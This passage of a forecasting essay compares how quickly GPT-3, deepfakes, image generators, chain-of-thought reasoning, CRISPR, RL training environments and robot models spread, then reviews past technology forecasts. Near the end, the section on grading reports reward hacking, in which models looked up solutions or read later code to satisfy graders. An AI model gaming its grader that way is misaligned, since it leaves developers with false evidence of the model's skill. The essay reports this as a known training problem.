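By 2026, the claim about access was hard to dispute. KUER's *Think you can spot a deepfake?* (2026) describes a study at Utah Valley University for which students made convincing fakes in a few days, using public tools and an old laptop. Brandon Amacher, who directs a technology policy lab there, concluded that the capability is "available to anyone". Students in a university lab are not typical of the general public, but they are much closer to it than Ume was.

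### Can people tell?

Whether the fakes are "perfectly real" depends on who or what is trying to detect them. Futurism took Li to mean that they would fool the naked eye. Li told WBUR that even the best possible algorithm would fail to detect them, which is a much higher standard. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary viewers.

*As good as chance*, a review of 56 papers with searches up to October 2024, pooled studies of deepfake videos and found that people were right 57.3% of the time. The interval, 47.8% to 66.6%, includes the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy varies widely between clips, however. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, list video studies with accuracies from 58% to 89%, and describe one in which viewers detected 71% of the "easy" fakes and 25% of the "very difficult" ones. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio,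 and video* cites a test with 166 clips from a large public collection, in which viewers did significantly better than chance. It concludes that deepfakes were not yet consistently indistinguishable from real video.

Some figures on deepfake detection are less alarming than they sound. In Which?'s *Can you spot a deepfake?* (2026), 70% of 514 British adults failed to classify all of their videos correctly. Each saw three videos, and only one person in eight would get all three right by guessing. If each answer was independent, the 30% who got all three right imply an accuracy of about 67% per video (the cube root of 0.30). In the Utah study, only 16% of more than 600 people could tell real from fake, but the other 84% include people who said they were unsure, so the 16% can't be compared with an accuracy rate on a test where guessing gives 50%.

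Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, found that people did little better than chance at identifying a deepfake, even when warned. Told that at least one of five videos was a deepfake, 21.6% of people picked only the right one, compared with the 20% expected from choosing one video at random. Without a warning, people who saw the deepfake were no more likely to notice anything odd (32.9%) than people who saw only real videos (34.1%). This second result may matter more in practice, because deepfakes on social media seldom come with a warning.

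Viewers still had some success detecting face swaps in 2026. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026), 195 young adults watched short clips of public figures speaking, some with swapped faces or altered lips, and correctly identified 72% of the fakes and 79% of the real clips. The fakes came from YouTube and similar sites, so they may not match the best that current tools can produce. The viewers could also draw on what they knew about the speakers.

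Video generators, which produce a whole scene from a description, have overtaken face-swapping as a way for beginners to make fakes. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants told real clips from generated ones with 62.5% accuracy. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, gave generators the first frame of real footage of wars, disasters and other crises. Reviewers recognised 68.6% of the clips from open-source generators as fake, compared with 52.9% of those from commercial generators and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0. All five reviewers mistook the same 633 generated clips for real footage.

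By 2026 an untrained person could make some videos that most viewers would accept as real, though not reliably and not always by swapping faces. If Li had given his twelve-month forecast an 80% probability, his Brier score would have been 0.64. He moved his date because access was improving, but realism was improving more slowly.

Deepfakes also came into wide use before the technique was perfected. Michigan Public cites a 2019 report by Sensity, a company that tracks visual threats, which found that pornography made without the subject's consent accounted for over 90% of deepfakes online. The political deepfakes that people had feared in the 2020 election largely failed to appear, because lies and crude edits already worked well enough.

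### Text-to-image generation

In 2016, researchers could generate tiny pictures of birds and flowers from captions, using networks they had trained on those subjects. By 2021, hobbyists were using shared programs that combined two published models and slowly produced dreamlike pictures from almost any phrase. Running the programs took some patience with code.

Around New Year 2021, OpenAI announced DALL·E, a smaller version of GPT-3 trained on captioned pictures. The public could see its output but could not use the model. The forecaster who guessed in March 2019 that GPT-3 would turn text into pictures was wrong about the model, but OpenAI announced one that could do this only about seven months after GPT-3's release.

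GLIDE, OpenAI's next system, was a diffusion model. During training, software adds random noise to captioned pictures, and the network learns to predict the noise so that it can be subtracted. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. GLIDE follows the text closely because at each step the network makes two predictions of the noise, one with the caption and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

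noise to remove = *n*(no caption) + *s* × [*n*(caption) − *n*(no caption)]

With *s* = 1, this is the ordinary prediction with the caption. Raising *s* to 3 triples the caption's effect, so the pictures fit the words better but vary less from one attempt to the next.

The timeline in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) dates GLIDE to November 2021, although the GLIDE paper went online that December.

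| Date in OpenAI's timeline | Who could use OpenAI's image generator |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users of DALL·E 2 |
| April 2022 | Another 1,000 people a week |
| June 2022 | Over a million new users, in a beta with prices |
| September 2022 | Anyone who signed up; 1.5 million users made over 2 million pictures a day |

The 1.5 million users in September typed a description, as the 200 in the spring had, and did not need to learn anything more. OpenAI's examples were strings of phrases such as "Cyberpunk cat, 90s Japan anime style", which suggests that knowing the names of styles helped, but a beginner could get a picture on the first attempt. The stages of being obtainable and being usable without training therefore arrived together. OpenAI set the date by controlling admission, since at 1,000 people a week it would have taken nearly 29 years to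 admit 1.5 million.

OpenAI said that better filters against sexual and violent pictures had made the wider release possible. It also had a new competitor in Stable Diffusion, a model of similar ability that Stability AI and its academic partners released on 22 August 2022. Anybody could download the model and run it on a good gaming computer. It saves computation by removing noise from a compressed version of the picture and enlarging the result at the end. OpenAI dropped its waitlist five weeks after Stable Diffusion's release. Altman's email about getting a language model out before a competitor did dates from the same week, though this doesn't prove that Stable Diffusion caused OpenAI to drop the waitlist.

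Open sign-up came ten months after GLIDE, compared with eighteen months for GPT-3. Use on the scale of ChatGPT took longer. In spring 2025, after adding a new image generator to ChatGPT, OpenAI said that more than 130 million people had used the generator in about a week.

### Step-by-step reasoning

In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google described chain-of-thought prompting, a way of writing few-shot prompts that includes the reasoning between each question and its answer. In one arithmetic example, they wrote that Roger had 5 balls, that 2 cans of 3 balls are 6 more, and that 5 + 6 = 11. Given such examples, the model also wrote out steps for a new question. With eight of them, Google's PaLM solved 57% of a set of school mathematics problems, up from 18% with examples that gave only the answers.

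Writing out intermediate results helps partly because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. To answer at once, it must do the whole calculation in a single pass. Each intermediate result it writes first gives it another pass, and it can read those results back from the text.

The technique took little skill, but a user had to know it existed and be able to write good worked solutions. Some users of GPT-3 had noticed a similar effect in 2020. Outsiders could use the technique from the day the paper appeared, because it involved only text and the waitlist for GPT-3 had ended two months earlier. In May 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the worked solutions were often unnecessary. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised a GPT-3 model's score on one set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79%.

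Developers then trained chatbots to show their working without being asked, as they had earlier trained models to follow instructions. OpenAI went further with o1, which it previewed in September 2024. It used reinforcement learning to strengthen the chains of reasoning that led to correct answers, so the model learned to try different approaches and correct itself. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics contest, compared with 12% for its ordinary model.

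At first, only paying customers could use the preview, with a limit of 30 messages a week. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that people could use for free or download. OpenAI gave its free users a small reasoning model later that month.

Free access alone did not bring wide use, however. Until August 2025, ChatGPT's users had to select a reasoning model from a menu or press a button, and free users mostly ignored the option during the six months they had it. OpenAI then introduced GPT-5, which switches to reasoning automatically when a question needs longer thought. According to Altman, the daily share of free users who used reasoning rose from under 1% to 7% within days, and the share of subscribers from 7% to 24%. By 2026, the main chatbots reasoned on difficult questions by default, and hardly anyone needed to know the phrase from 2022.

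Wei and colleagues expected cost to be the obstacle to wider use of chain-of-thought prompting, because they found that it helped only very large models, which are expensive to run. They suggested looking for a way to get the same effect in small models. They gave no date, so their prediction can't be scored, but the concern was reasonable. About three years passed before DeepSeek published small models that had learned to reason from R1's output.

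### Gene editing

CRISPR is an example from outside computing. To edit a gene, biologists usually cut the DNA at a chosen place and let the cell repair it. The repair often disables the gene or copies in a new sequence the biologist supplied. The hard part was always cutting in the right place.

The first programmable tools were zinc-finger nucleases, which date from 1996. A zinc finger is a small piece of protein that recognises about three letters of DNA. Biologists joined several into a chain that matched the sequence they wanted to cut, then attached a DNA-cutting enzyme. But neighbouring fingers affect each other, so a chain that should have worked often failed, and biologists had to design and test a new pair of proteins for each target. Most laboratories worked with a specialist group or paid a company.

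TALENs, which appeared around 2010, were easier to design. Each of their building blocks recognises one letter of DNA, and the blocks interfere with each other much less, so design became almost mechanical. But a biologist still had to build two new proteins for every target, from long runs of nearly identical DNA that are awkward to assemble.

In June 2012, Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues showed that Cas9, a protein from the immune system of bacteria, cuts wherever a short piece of RNA directs it. To aim it, a biologist does the following:

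1. Find a stretch of about 20 letters in the target gene that lies next to a certain short pattern, which is common in most genomes.
2. Order a piece of RNA with the matching sequence, or DNA that encodes it.
3. Put it into the cells together with Cas9.
4. Read the DNA afterwards to check the edit.

In CRISPR gene editing, the Cas9 protein is the same for every target, and only the guide RNA changes. Few-shot prompting was convenient for the same reason, since the model stayed the same and only the prompt changed. *Nature* reported in 2015 that a zinc-finger nuclease, an earlier gene-editing tool, had cost $5,000 or more to order, while the materials for a CRISPR experiment could cost as little as $30.

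CRISPR gene editing spread quickly. Several groups had used it to edit human cells by January 2013, seven months after the first paper. Addgene, a non-profit that stores DNA constructs and posts them to researchers, began distributing CRISPR constructs almost at once and sent about 100,000 to several thousand laboratories within about five years. The number of papers mentioning CRISPR in PubMed, the main biomedical index, rose from just over 100 in 2012 to more than 1,000 in 2015.

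Not all experts expected this. Dana Carroll, a pioneer of zinc-finger nucleases, reviewed the new method in September 2012. He thought it well worth trying but warned that there was no guarantee Cas9 would work on DNA as it is packed in animal and plant cells. His doubts were reasonable because nobody had yet shown that it did, but experiments resolved them four months later.

CRISPR removed the need to engineer proteins, but its users are still specialists, who must be able to grow cells, get the parts into them and check for cuts in the wrong places. It passed from a few experts in gene editing to molecular biologists in general, much as BERT passed from people who build language models to people who use them in their work. Hobbyists can buy kits for editing harmless bacteria, but these come with a prepared experiment. Patients rely on the technique but don't use it themselves. Britain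 approved the first CRISPR treatment, for two inherited blood diseases, in November 2023, more than eleven years after the first paper.

### The intervals compared

Numbers in brackets are months since the demonstration in the same row. Several dates are approximate because a technique rarely reaches a stage on a single day.

| Technique | Demonstrated | Obtainable | Usable without training | In wide use |
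|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained language models | January 2018 | By autumn 2018 (under 10) | Not reached for fine-tuning | Mid-2019 among specialists (18); October 2019 through Google Search (21) |
| Face-swapped video | Late 2017 | Early 2018 (a few) | August 2019 for preset clips (about 20); August 2024 for live video, with flaws (about 80) | September 2019 in China, for preset clips (about 21) |
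| Text-to-image generation | November 2021 | August 2022 (9) | September 2022 (10) | Spring 2025 (40) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | January 2022 | At once (0) | September 2024 for subscribers (32); January 2025 for free (36) | August 2025 (43) |
| CRISPR | June 2012 | Early 2013 (about 7) | Not reached | 2015 among laboratories (about 36) |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | November 2021 (18) | January 2022 (20) | End of 2022 (30) |

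Outsiders could get every technique in the table within eighteen months. The time until untrained people could use them varies far more, from ten months to more than six years, and two never became usable without training. A forecaster who knows only when a technique was published can therefore say something useful about when outsiders will be able to get it, but very little about when untrained people will be able to use it.

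The intervals also depend on the starting date, and hindsight makes them look short because each row begins with the version that turned out to work. If the row for pictures started with the birds and flowers of 2016, the interval before open sign-up would be six years instead of ten months. The row for gene editing would start in 1996, and the technique would take nearly two decades to become routine in laboratories. In 2016, nobody could know whether the interval for text-to-image generation had begun, and a forecaster looking at a technique today has the same difficulty.

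## Predictions that reinforcement learning and robotics will repeat GPT-3's step

The techniques compared so far had all spread already, but a forecaster who argues from GPT-3 has to judge a technique that may not spread. Two such techniques are often compared to GPT-3: reinforcement learning (RL) for language models and robot control.

### An estimate in years of human work

In June 2025, Barnett and colleagues predicted a GPT-3 moment for reinforcement learning. Their company, Mechanize, builds training environments for coding agents. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* reports an April 2026 funding round that valued the company at $500 million.

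An environment is the setting in which a model acts during training, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, together with the actions it can take there. Barber and Denain, who collected answers from 18 people in the business for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, describe tasks such as summarising a company's revenue by region in that spreadsheet. A grader, usually another program, checks the result. Training then works like this:

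1. The model attempts the same task several times, for example 16.
2. The grader scores each attempt, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The training algorithm compares each score with the group's average and changes the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely.

In GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, the strength of the push is

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

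If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets +1.7 and each failure −0.6. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need tasks that are hard but not impossible for the model. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3 times in 100.

Barnett and colleagues measure the amount of training by how long people would take over the same tasks. R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, that is 50,000 hours, or nearly six years without a break. R1's RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and they take 6 × 10²⁶ as the size of an RL run that would match the largest runs of ordinary text training. If the tasks grow in proportion, the requirement is

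6 years × (6 × 10²⁶ / 6 × 10²³) = 6,000 years

They treat 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude. The estimate assumes that future models will attempt each task about as often as R1 did, which they admit is uncertain. If models made four times as many attempts per task, the same computation would cover 1,500 years' worth of tasks.

To make the figure seem attainable, they compare it with the roughly 10,000 years of human effort that went into Windows Server 2008 or the game Grand Theft Auto V. That comparison is probably too generous, because 6,000 years round the clock equals about 26,000 working years of about 2,000 hours each.

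Buying the tasks one at a time would also be expensive. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 per task. If an average task took a person eight hours, 6,000 years would be 6.6 million tasks, which would cost $6.6 billion at $1,000 each. By comparison, Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year.

Barnett and colleagues call their solution replication training. Each task consists of a detailed specification and an existing program, and the model must write a new program that behaves exactly the same way. Software is plentiful on the internet, as text was for GPT-3, and the new program can be checked against the original. They concede that good tests still take a lot of engineering and that programmers seldom need exact copies. They also doubt that this training would make a model competent at management or at planning outside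 software.

### Environments by the thousand

Developers have since built many more environments, much as the essay predicted. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that DeepSeek built thousands for its V3.2 model. Wang, Xu and colleagues generated 1,000 of their own by having a language model invent a setting, such as an online shop, then write ten tasks for it, along with a database, tools for using the database and code to check the outcome. This cost only about $57 per hundred environments, but many had bugs. Two other language models inspected a sample of 100, and one found bugs in 74 of them and the other in 83.

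*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, lists 50,000 synthetic tasks for general tool use alone. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes turning past bug fixes on GitHub, a code-sharing site, into a large collection of checkable tasks. This resembles replication training in that it reuses software people have already written, but the model repairs a program instead of copying one. By July 2026, Microsoft's *Echoverse TechReport 2* (2026) could cite several recent methods that produce hundreds of environments and thousands of tasks.

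These counts are hard to compare. Barber and Denain note that a coding environment often contains a single task, while a copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that a setting should count as a new environment only if its rules are different, because a model can practise thousands of tasks under one set of rules without learning to cope with another.

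The published collections of tasks are still small when measured by the time a person would need to complete them. If each of Xiaomi's 50,000 tasks took an hour, the total would be 5.7 years, about the same as for R1's mathematics problems and a thousandth of what Barnett and colleagues called for. The leading American companies may be much further along. Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January, in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, that major gains in capability were coming from more computation for RL, but the companies do not publish the totals that would show how far along they are.

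### How far the training carries over

Adding more training environments would matter little if models improved only in the environments they were trained in. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small language models, each in one of five text-based environments, and tested them in all five. The table shows the changes in score, in percentage points, for a 7-billion-parameter model.

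| Environment used for training | Change there | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (buying products online) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (making items in a game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| AlfWorld (household chores) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The skills that did carry over were fairly specific. Training on SearchQA raised the score on WebShop by 18 points, because both require good search queries. But training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%, because BabyAI lists the permitted actions at every step and the model had learned to rely on that list.

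This supports Barnett and colleagues' view that narrow training gives narrow abilities. They propose more varied training as the remedy, which Wang and colleagues tested more directly. Wang and colleagues trained models on up to 526 of their synthetic environments and tested them on three outside benchmarks for using software tools. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 10 environments did much worse than it had without the training. It did substantially better with 100 environments and improved further with 526.

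The gains were uneven. A model with 8 billion parameters improved from 53.8% to 65.9% on one benchmark, from 26.4% to 33.5% on another, and from 6.7% to 11.2% on the third, which uses real online services. On the first benchmark, it gained 27 points on the simplest tasks but only 1 point on the hardest. The benchmarks are also a weak test of the "entirely new tasks" in the forecast, because they consist of calling software tools, as the training did.

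The other evidence has similar limits. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) found steady improvement as the number of environments for operating apps rose from 240 to 969, but the improvement was measured in environments the researchers had synthesised themselves. Xiaomi's developers report that RL on coding also improved their model's mathematics and general reasoning. That would be wider transfer than the academic studies found, and it may be more typical of large models, but it is a developer's account of its own product.

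None of these experiments tests the ability that made GPT-3 a precedent, which was to roughly match an ordinary fine-tuned model after reading a few examples. An equivalent test would give a model a few worked examples of a new job and check whether it does the job as well as a model trained on it by RL. Researchers would also have to test the same model before its RL training, because language models could already learn from prompts without RL.

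### What "soon" would have to mean

Barnett and colleagues gave no date, probability or measure, so nobody can score their forecast yet. If "soon" means two years, a version that could be scored might read: "By 20 June 2027, a developer will publish a model trained by RL in at least 1,000 environments. Given ten examples or fewer, the model will do as well on 10 out of 20 unfamiliar tasks as models of the same size trained by RL on each of those tasks."

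The essay's arithmetic makes two years look short. If the largest RL runs grew tenfold each year from the size of R1, which came out in January 2025, they would reach the thousandfold increase in January 2028. At fourfold a year, they would reach it around the end of 2029. Some companies may have started from a larger base than R1, and the ability might appear before the full thousandfold increase, just as few-shot prompting improved at every size of GPT-3. Anyone who accepts the calculation but still expects the result by mid-2027 has to rely on one of these possibilities.

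### RT-2 and the date of robotics' GPT-3 moment

People disagree about whether robotics has already taken this step. They also use two milestones that are easy to confuse. A "GPT-3 moment" is a research result that shows a general model handling many tasks, and a "ChatGPT moment" is usually when many people find the technology useful. For language models, the second came thirty months after the first.

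The newsletter Understanding AI (September 2026) dates the GPT-3 moment for robots to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. Google built it from PaLM-E, a language model that also understands images. Over 17 months, workers had steered 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 short jobs in three test kitchens, such as picking up objects and opening drawers. Google trained PaLM-E on recordings of these jobs so that it would produce movements instead of sentences. RT-2 controls a robot as follows:

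1. The model receives a picture from the robot's camera and a question, such as what the robot should do to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift.
2. It answers with eight numbers. One indicates whether to continue, three give the gripper's movement, three its rotation, and the last how far to open it.
3. The robot moves a few inches, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats, often dozens of times.

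The robot put the can beside a photograph of Taylor Swift, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. The model had learned from the web what she looked like and connected this with a movement it had learned in the kitchens. It could also handle objects and work in kitchens it had not seen before.

Like GPT-3, RT-2 was large and could follow a wide range of instructions. Its models had billions of parameters, while its predecessor had 35 million. But in this example only the object was new, since moving a can was a familiar kind of action. The robot was also slow and clumsy. The smallest RT-2 produced about five actions a second, and smooth movement needs about fifty. Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2 and now runs the robotics company Physical Intelligence, remembered "huge, huge excitement" at the time but also called the demonstration "pretty pathetic". His company's newer models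 produce up to 50 actions at once, so the robot doesn't have to wait for the next instruction.

Others put robots at an earlier stage. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* points to simple jobs they still can't do, such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables. If few-shot learning is GPT-3's defining feature, RT-2 is also better compared to GPT-2, and the better candidate for a GPT-3 moment in robotics came three years after RT-2.

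### One demonstration in place of training

In August 2026 the American company Generalist announced GEN-1.5, a model that can attempt a new physical task after a single demonstration. According to Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, a person performs the task once with a pair of handheld grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds. The recorded sensor readings and gripper movements go into the model's 30-second memory, as an example goes into GPT-3's prompt. The robot then tries the task with no change to the model's parameters.

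| Method | Data for the new task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration in the prompt | 3 to 12 seconds | 59% |
| Ten small parameter updates | 5 minutes, about 50 demonstrations | 83% |

Generalist tested ten short tasks, such as unzipping a pouch and taking money out of a wallet. It reported that its previous model averaged 99% on a different set of simple tasks after an hour of robot data for each. A demonstration in the prompt is therefore much quicker to supply than training data, but less reliable. The same was true of GPT-3's examples compared with full fine-tuning.

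Generalist did not train the model specifically to learn from demonstrations. The company suggests that physical work may share the features that encourage in-context learning in text, where items recur in clusters and many are rare, or that the model learned to continue repetitive movements. It describes the brief parameter updates as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows". The announcement doesn't report success rates on the same tasks with no demonstration or with a misleading one, like the wrong labels Min and colleagues tested, so it is unclear how much the demonstration itself contributes.

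Generalist's claims about GEN-1.5 have no independent validation, according to Humanoid Guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning*. Wired journalists who watched the robots found their performance inconsistent, and the company confirmed this, according to Xataka's *Hasta ahora había que entrenar a un robot para cada tarea nueva*. Ted Xiao, who used to work on robots at Google DeepMind, gave the most favourable outside opinion. Wallstreetcn's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* reports that the sudden gain in ability reminded him of using GPT-3 for the first time.

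Generalist makes the full argument from precedent. It argues that robots have always needed an expert to program them, but that "anyone" can work with one if showing it what to do is enough. The results show that a robot can learn from a demonstration, but no trial measured how many beginners could get a working robot by recording the demonstrations themselves. With a 59% success rate, the robot would also fail often enough that somebody would have to watch it. A job made up of two such tasks in a row would succeed 35% of the time if the failures were independent.

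### Forecasts of a ChatGPT moment for robots

Wang Xingxing, who runs the Chinese robot maker Unitree, shortened his forecast within months. In August 2026 he thought a ChatGPT moment for robotics could take a decade. That autumn he said it could come within one or two years, according to TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027*. In an October speech, he gave a range of one to three years, the Chinese newspaper Global Times reported.

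Hao Li shortened his deepfake forecast just as abruptly in 2019, but Wang had a better reason. Between Wang's two forecasts, OpenAI released a new language model, GPT-6 Astra, and a Stanford laboratory used it to control a Unitree robot, which tidied a kitchen it had never seen. Wang suggested that a successor might solve robot control directly. But one kitchen doesn't show how often the robot would succeed in others, and since a single release moved Wang's forecast from ten years to two, he was probably too confident in one of those forecasts.

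His two statements may not strictly contradict each other, since something that "could" take a decade could also arrive next year. Neither statement can turn out false. If he had given a probability for a stated date each time, readers could see how much he had changed his mind.

Wang did supply a test, which is rarer. Robots will have reached the milestone when they can complete 80% of the tasks people give them in 80% of unfamiliar places, from spoken or written commands alone. This is almost precise enough to settle a forecast, but it doesn't specify who chooses the tasks and places. It can also produce odd results. A robot that completed 80% of tasks in four homes out of five and none in the fifth would pass with an overall rate of 64%, while one that completed 79% everywhere would fail. The test measures capability, so a robot could pass it before many people owned one.

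Investors and other founders have made similar forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs an AI investment fund, told his investors that the moment might come in the second half of 2027, according to udn's *大舉押注機器人 AI股神：將迎來下個「 ChatGPT時刻」*. He argued that the time a robot needs to learn a new job had fallen from months to days. The chief scientist of Spirit AI, another robotics company, expects the moment by mid-2027. In Äripäev's *Silicon Valleys miljardifirma asutanud taanlane* (2026), the Danish technology founder Ulrik Stig Hansen says it has already arrived but that wide use is still years away, which fits the definition of a GPT-3 moment used here.

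Wang and Aschenbrenner have money at stake. Shares in Unitree, which Wang founded, began trading in August 2026, and Aschenbrenner's fund had invested in Physical Intelligence that spring. In its formal warning to shareholders, Unitree described humanoid robots as still in the early stages of commercialisation, a more cautious assessment than Wang gave in his speeches.

### Video and tables

Two other fields offer evidence that a model can take on new tasks from its input alone. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the video generator Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, such as to move a red square through a maze. They examined 18,384 videos across 62 kinds of task and seven more kinds that they scored numerically. Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor,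 Veo 2. Veo 3 scored 0.77 on finding the edges of objects, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised system.

The GPT-3 paper also described a general model that did many things but trailed the specialists. But the maze score counts a success if any of ten videos is right, so a user would need a way to recognise the right one. The instructions also contained no worked examples, so the results show zero-shot ability and give little evidence about learning from a demonstration.

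TabPFN, a model for tables of data, comes closer to GPT-3's few-shot learning. Suppose the bank wants to predict which customers will close their accounts. A specialist would normally train a model on past customers and spend hours tuning it. TabPFN takes the table of past customers as its prompt and fills in the missing outcomes without changing its parameters. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that TabPFN, in 2.8 seconds, beat a combination of the strongest rival methods tuned for four hours. It was designed for tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns.

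TabPFN was trained on roughly 100 million computer-generated tables, which shows that a field does not always need a huge store of real data to repeat GPT-3's step. However, a program can generate varied and realistic tables much more easily than it can accurately simulate a kitchen.

### Data for robots

Robotics has no existing supply of data like the web text used to train GPT-3. In a Berkeley dissertation, Letian Fu explains that robot data is expensive to collect and tied to particular hardware and surroundings, so robots do not yet benefit from scale as language models do.

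Robotics companies have started to collect their own training data. Generalist says it has trained its models on more than half a million hours of physical interaction, or about 57 years. Barnett and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's training text represents tens of thousands of years of writing. The gap is large, though an hour of movement and an hour of writing may not teach a model the same amount.

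Cheaper methods could reduce the shortage of data. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet describes a study from August 2026 in which five people wearing virtual reality headsets produced 75 hours of hand movements in a week. A real robot then needed only an hour or two of extra demonstrations. At that rate, a thousand such groups would match Generalist's half million hours in about seven weeks. The shortage is therefore mainly a matter of money and organisation, so it is more a reason to expect delay than failure. Videos of people at work could also help, if robots can learn from them without a record of the forces and finger positions.

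### Tasks that nobody can grade cheaply

Unlike text prediction, RL requires somebody to build a grader for every task. The model may learn to satisfy the grader without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees named it as a top concern. One described models that looked up the solution or read later versions of the code they were supposed to fix.

Wang and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with three kinds of grader and got quite different results. After training, it scored 51.9% on their first benchmark when the grader was a language model alone, 55.7% when it was code that checked the database, and 64.5% when it was both together. Replication training partly answers the objection, since the original program shows what the right behaviour is. But this works only for software, and even there a program can pass every test and still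 be badly designed.

The objection applies less to the robot models above. RT-2 and GEN-1.5 learned mostly by predicting recorded movements, so the recording supplied the answer, as text did for GPT-3. But robots will need graders to improve through their own trial and error, and it takes a camera and some judgement to tell whether a shirt is properly folded.

### Physical cost and safety

OpenAI could give another million people access to ChatGPT by running more computers, but manufacturers have to build each robot. China delivered more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, about 97% of the world total, according to Reuters figures cited by Cumhuriyet. If makers produced 80,000 this year and doubled their output every year, they would need more than ten years to build 100 million, the number of users ChatGPT was estimated to have after two months. Most of the 2025 robots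 also did little ordinary work. More than 85% went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported by Global Times.

The counterargument is that prices are falling and that better software could make existing machines more useful. Minval Politika's *The Economist*, a summary of an article in that magazine, reports that one Chinese company's average humanoid price fell by 72% in two years. The article still puts the first million humanoids in American homes 5 to 15 years away. It predicts that humanoids will spread first in homes, because household chores carry little risk. Cumhuriyet's columnist calls the home the final exam and expects factories and warehouses to come first.

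How risky chores are depends on who is in the house. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes an imagined care home in 2036 where robots carry coffee to frail residents and somebody asks for a bath that is "nice and toasty". A robot that misjudges the water can scald someone. The early GPT-3 was useful even though it was often wrong, because users could read its output before acting on it, whereas a robot's mistake has usually happened by the time anyone sees it. Makers can reduce the danger with weaker motors and safer tasks, but the robot then does less.

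### Choosing the moment afterwards

The analogy can also fit almost any course of events. By late 2026, commentators had variously said that robotics was in its GPT-2 era, that it had reached its GPT-3 moment in 2023, that it was near that moment in 2026, and that its ChatGPT moment had already arrived or would come in 2027. Each could cite evidence, because a new system usually shares at least one of GPT-3's features, such as its size, its range of tasks, or its ability to learn from examples.

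The forecast depends on which model counts as the GPT-3 moment for robotics. If it was RT-2, and robots kept to the timetable of language models, their ChatGPT moment would have come in January 2026. If it was GEN-1.5, the same timetable gives February 2029. The forecasts for 2027 fit neither date, so they must be based on something other than GPT-3's timetable, such as Wang's hopes for the next language model.

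A date chosen in hindsight can still be useful as history. Understanding AI gives reasons for choosing RT-2, and most robot models since then have followed its basic design. But a forecaster who uses the comparison has to decide in advance which feature matters and how to measure it. Wang's 80% test does this for robots, with some gaps. Barnett and colleagues named a feature, few-shot adaptation to new tasks, but didn't say how to measure it.

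## How technology forecasts in general have fared

Most of the forecasts about robots and reinforcement learning are too recent to score. Forecasts from earlier decades have passed their target dates, and several researchers have checked large sets of them. These sets include technologies that never arrived, which the comparison of GPT-3 with five successful techniques left out. But the researchers defined a correct forecast very differently, so their hit rates are hard to compare.

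### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities grade each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), where 2 meant "Okay" and 3 meant "Not Yet". About 45% of the forecasts had an average grade of 2 or better, which counted as correct.

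The experts gave some of their best grades to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, the business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. They gave the worst to those of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and inexpensive missile defence. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, and fewer than half in the other fields were. Albright suggested that this was because computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend.

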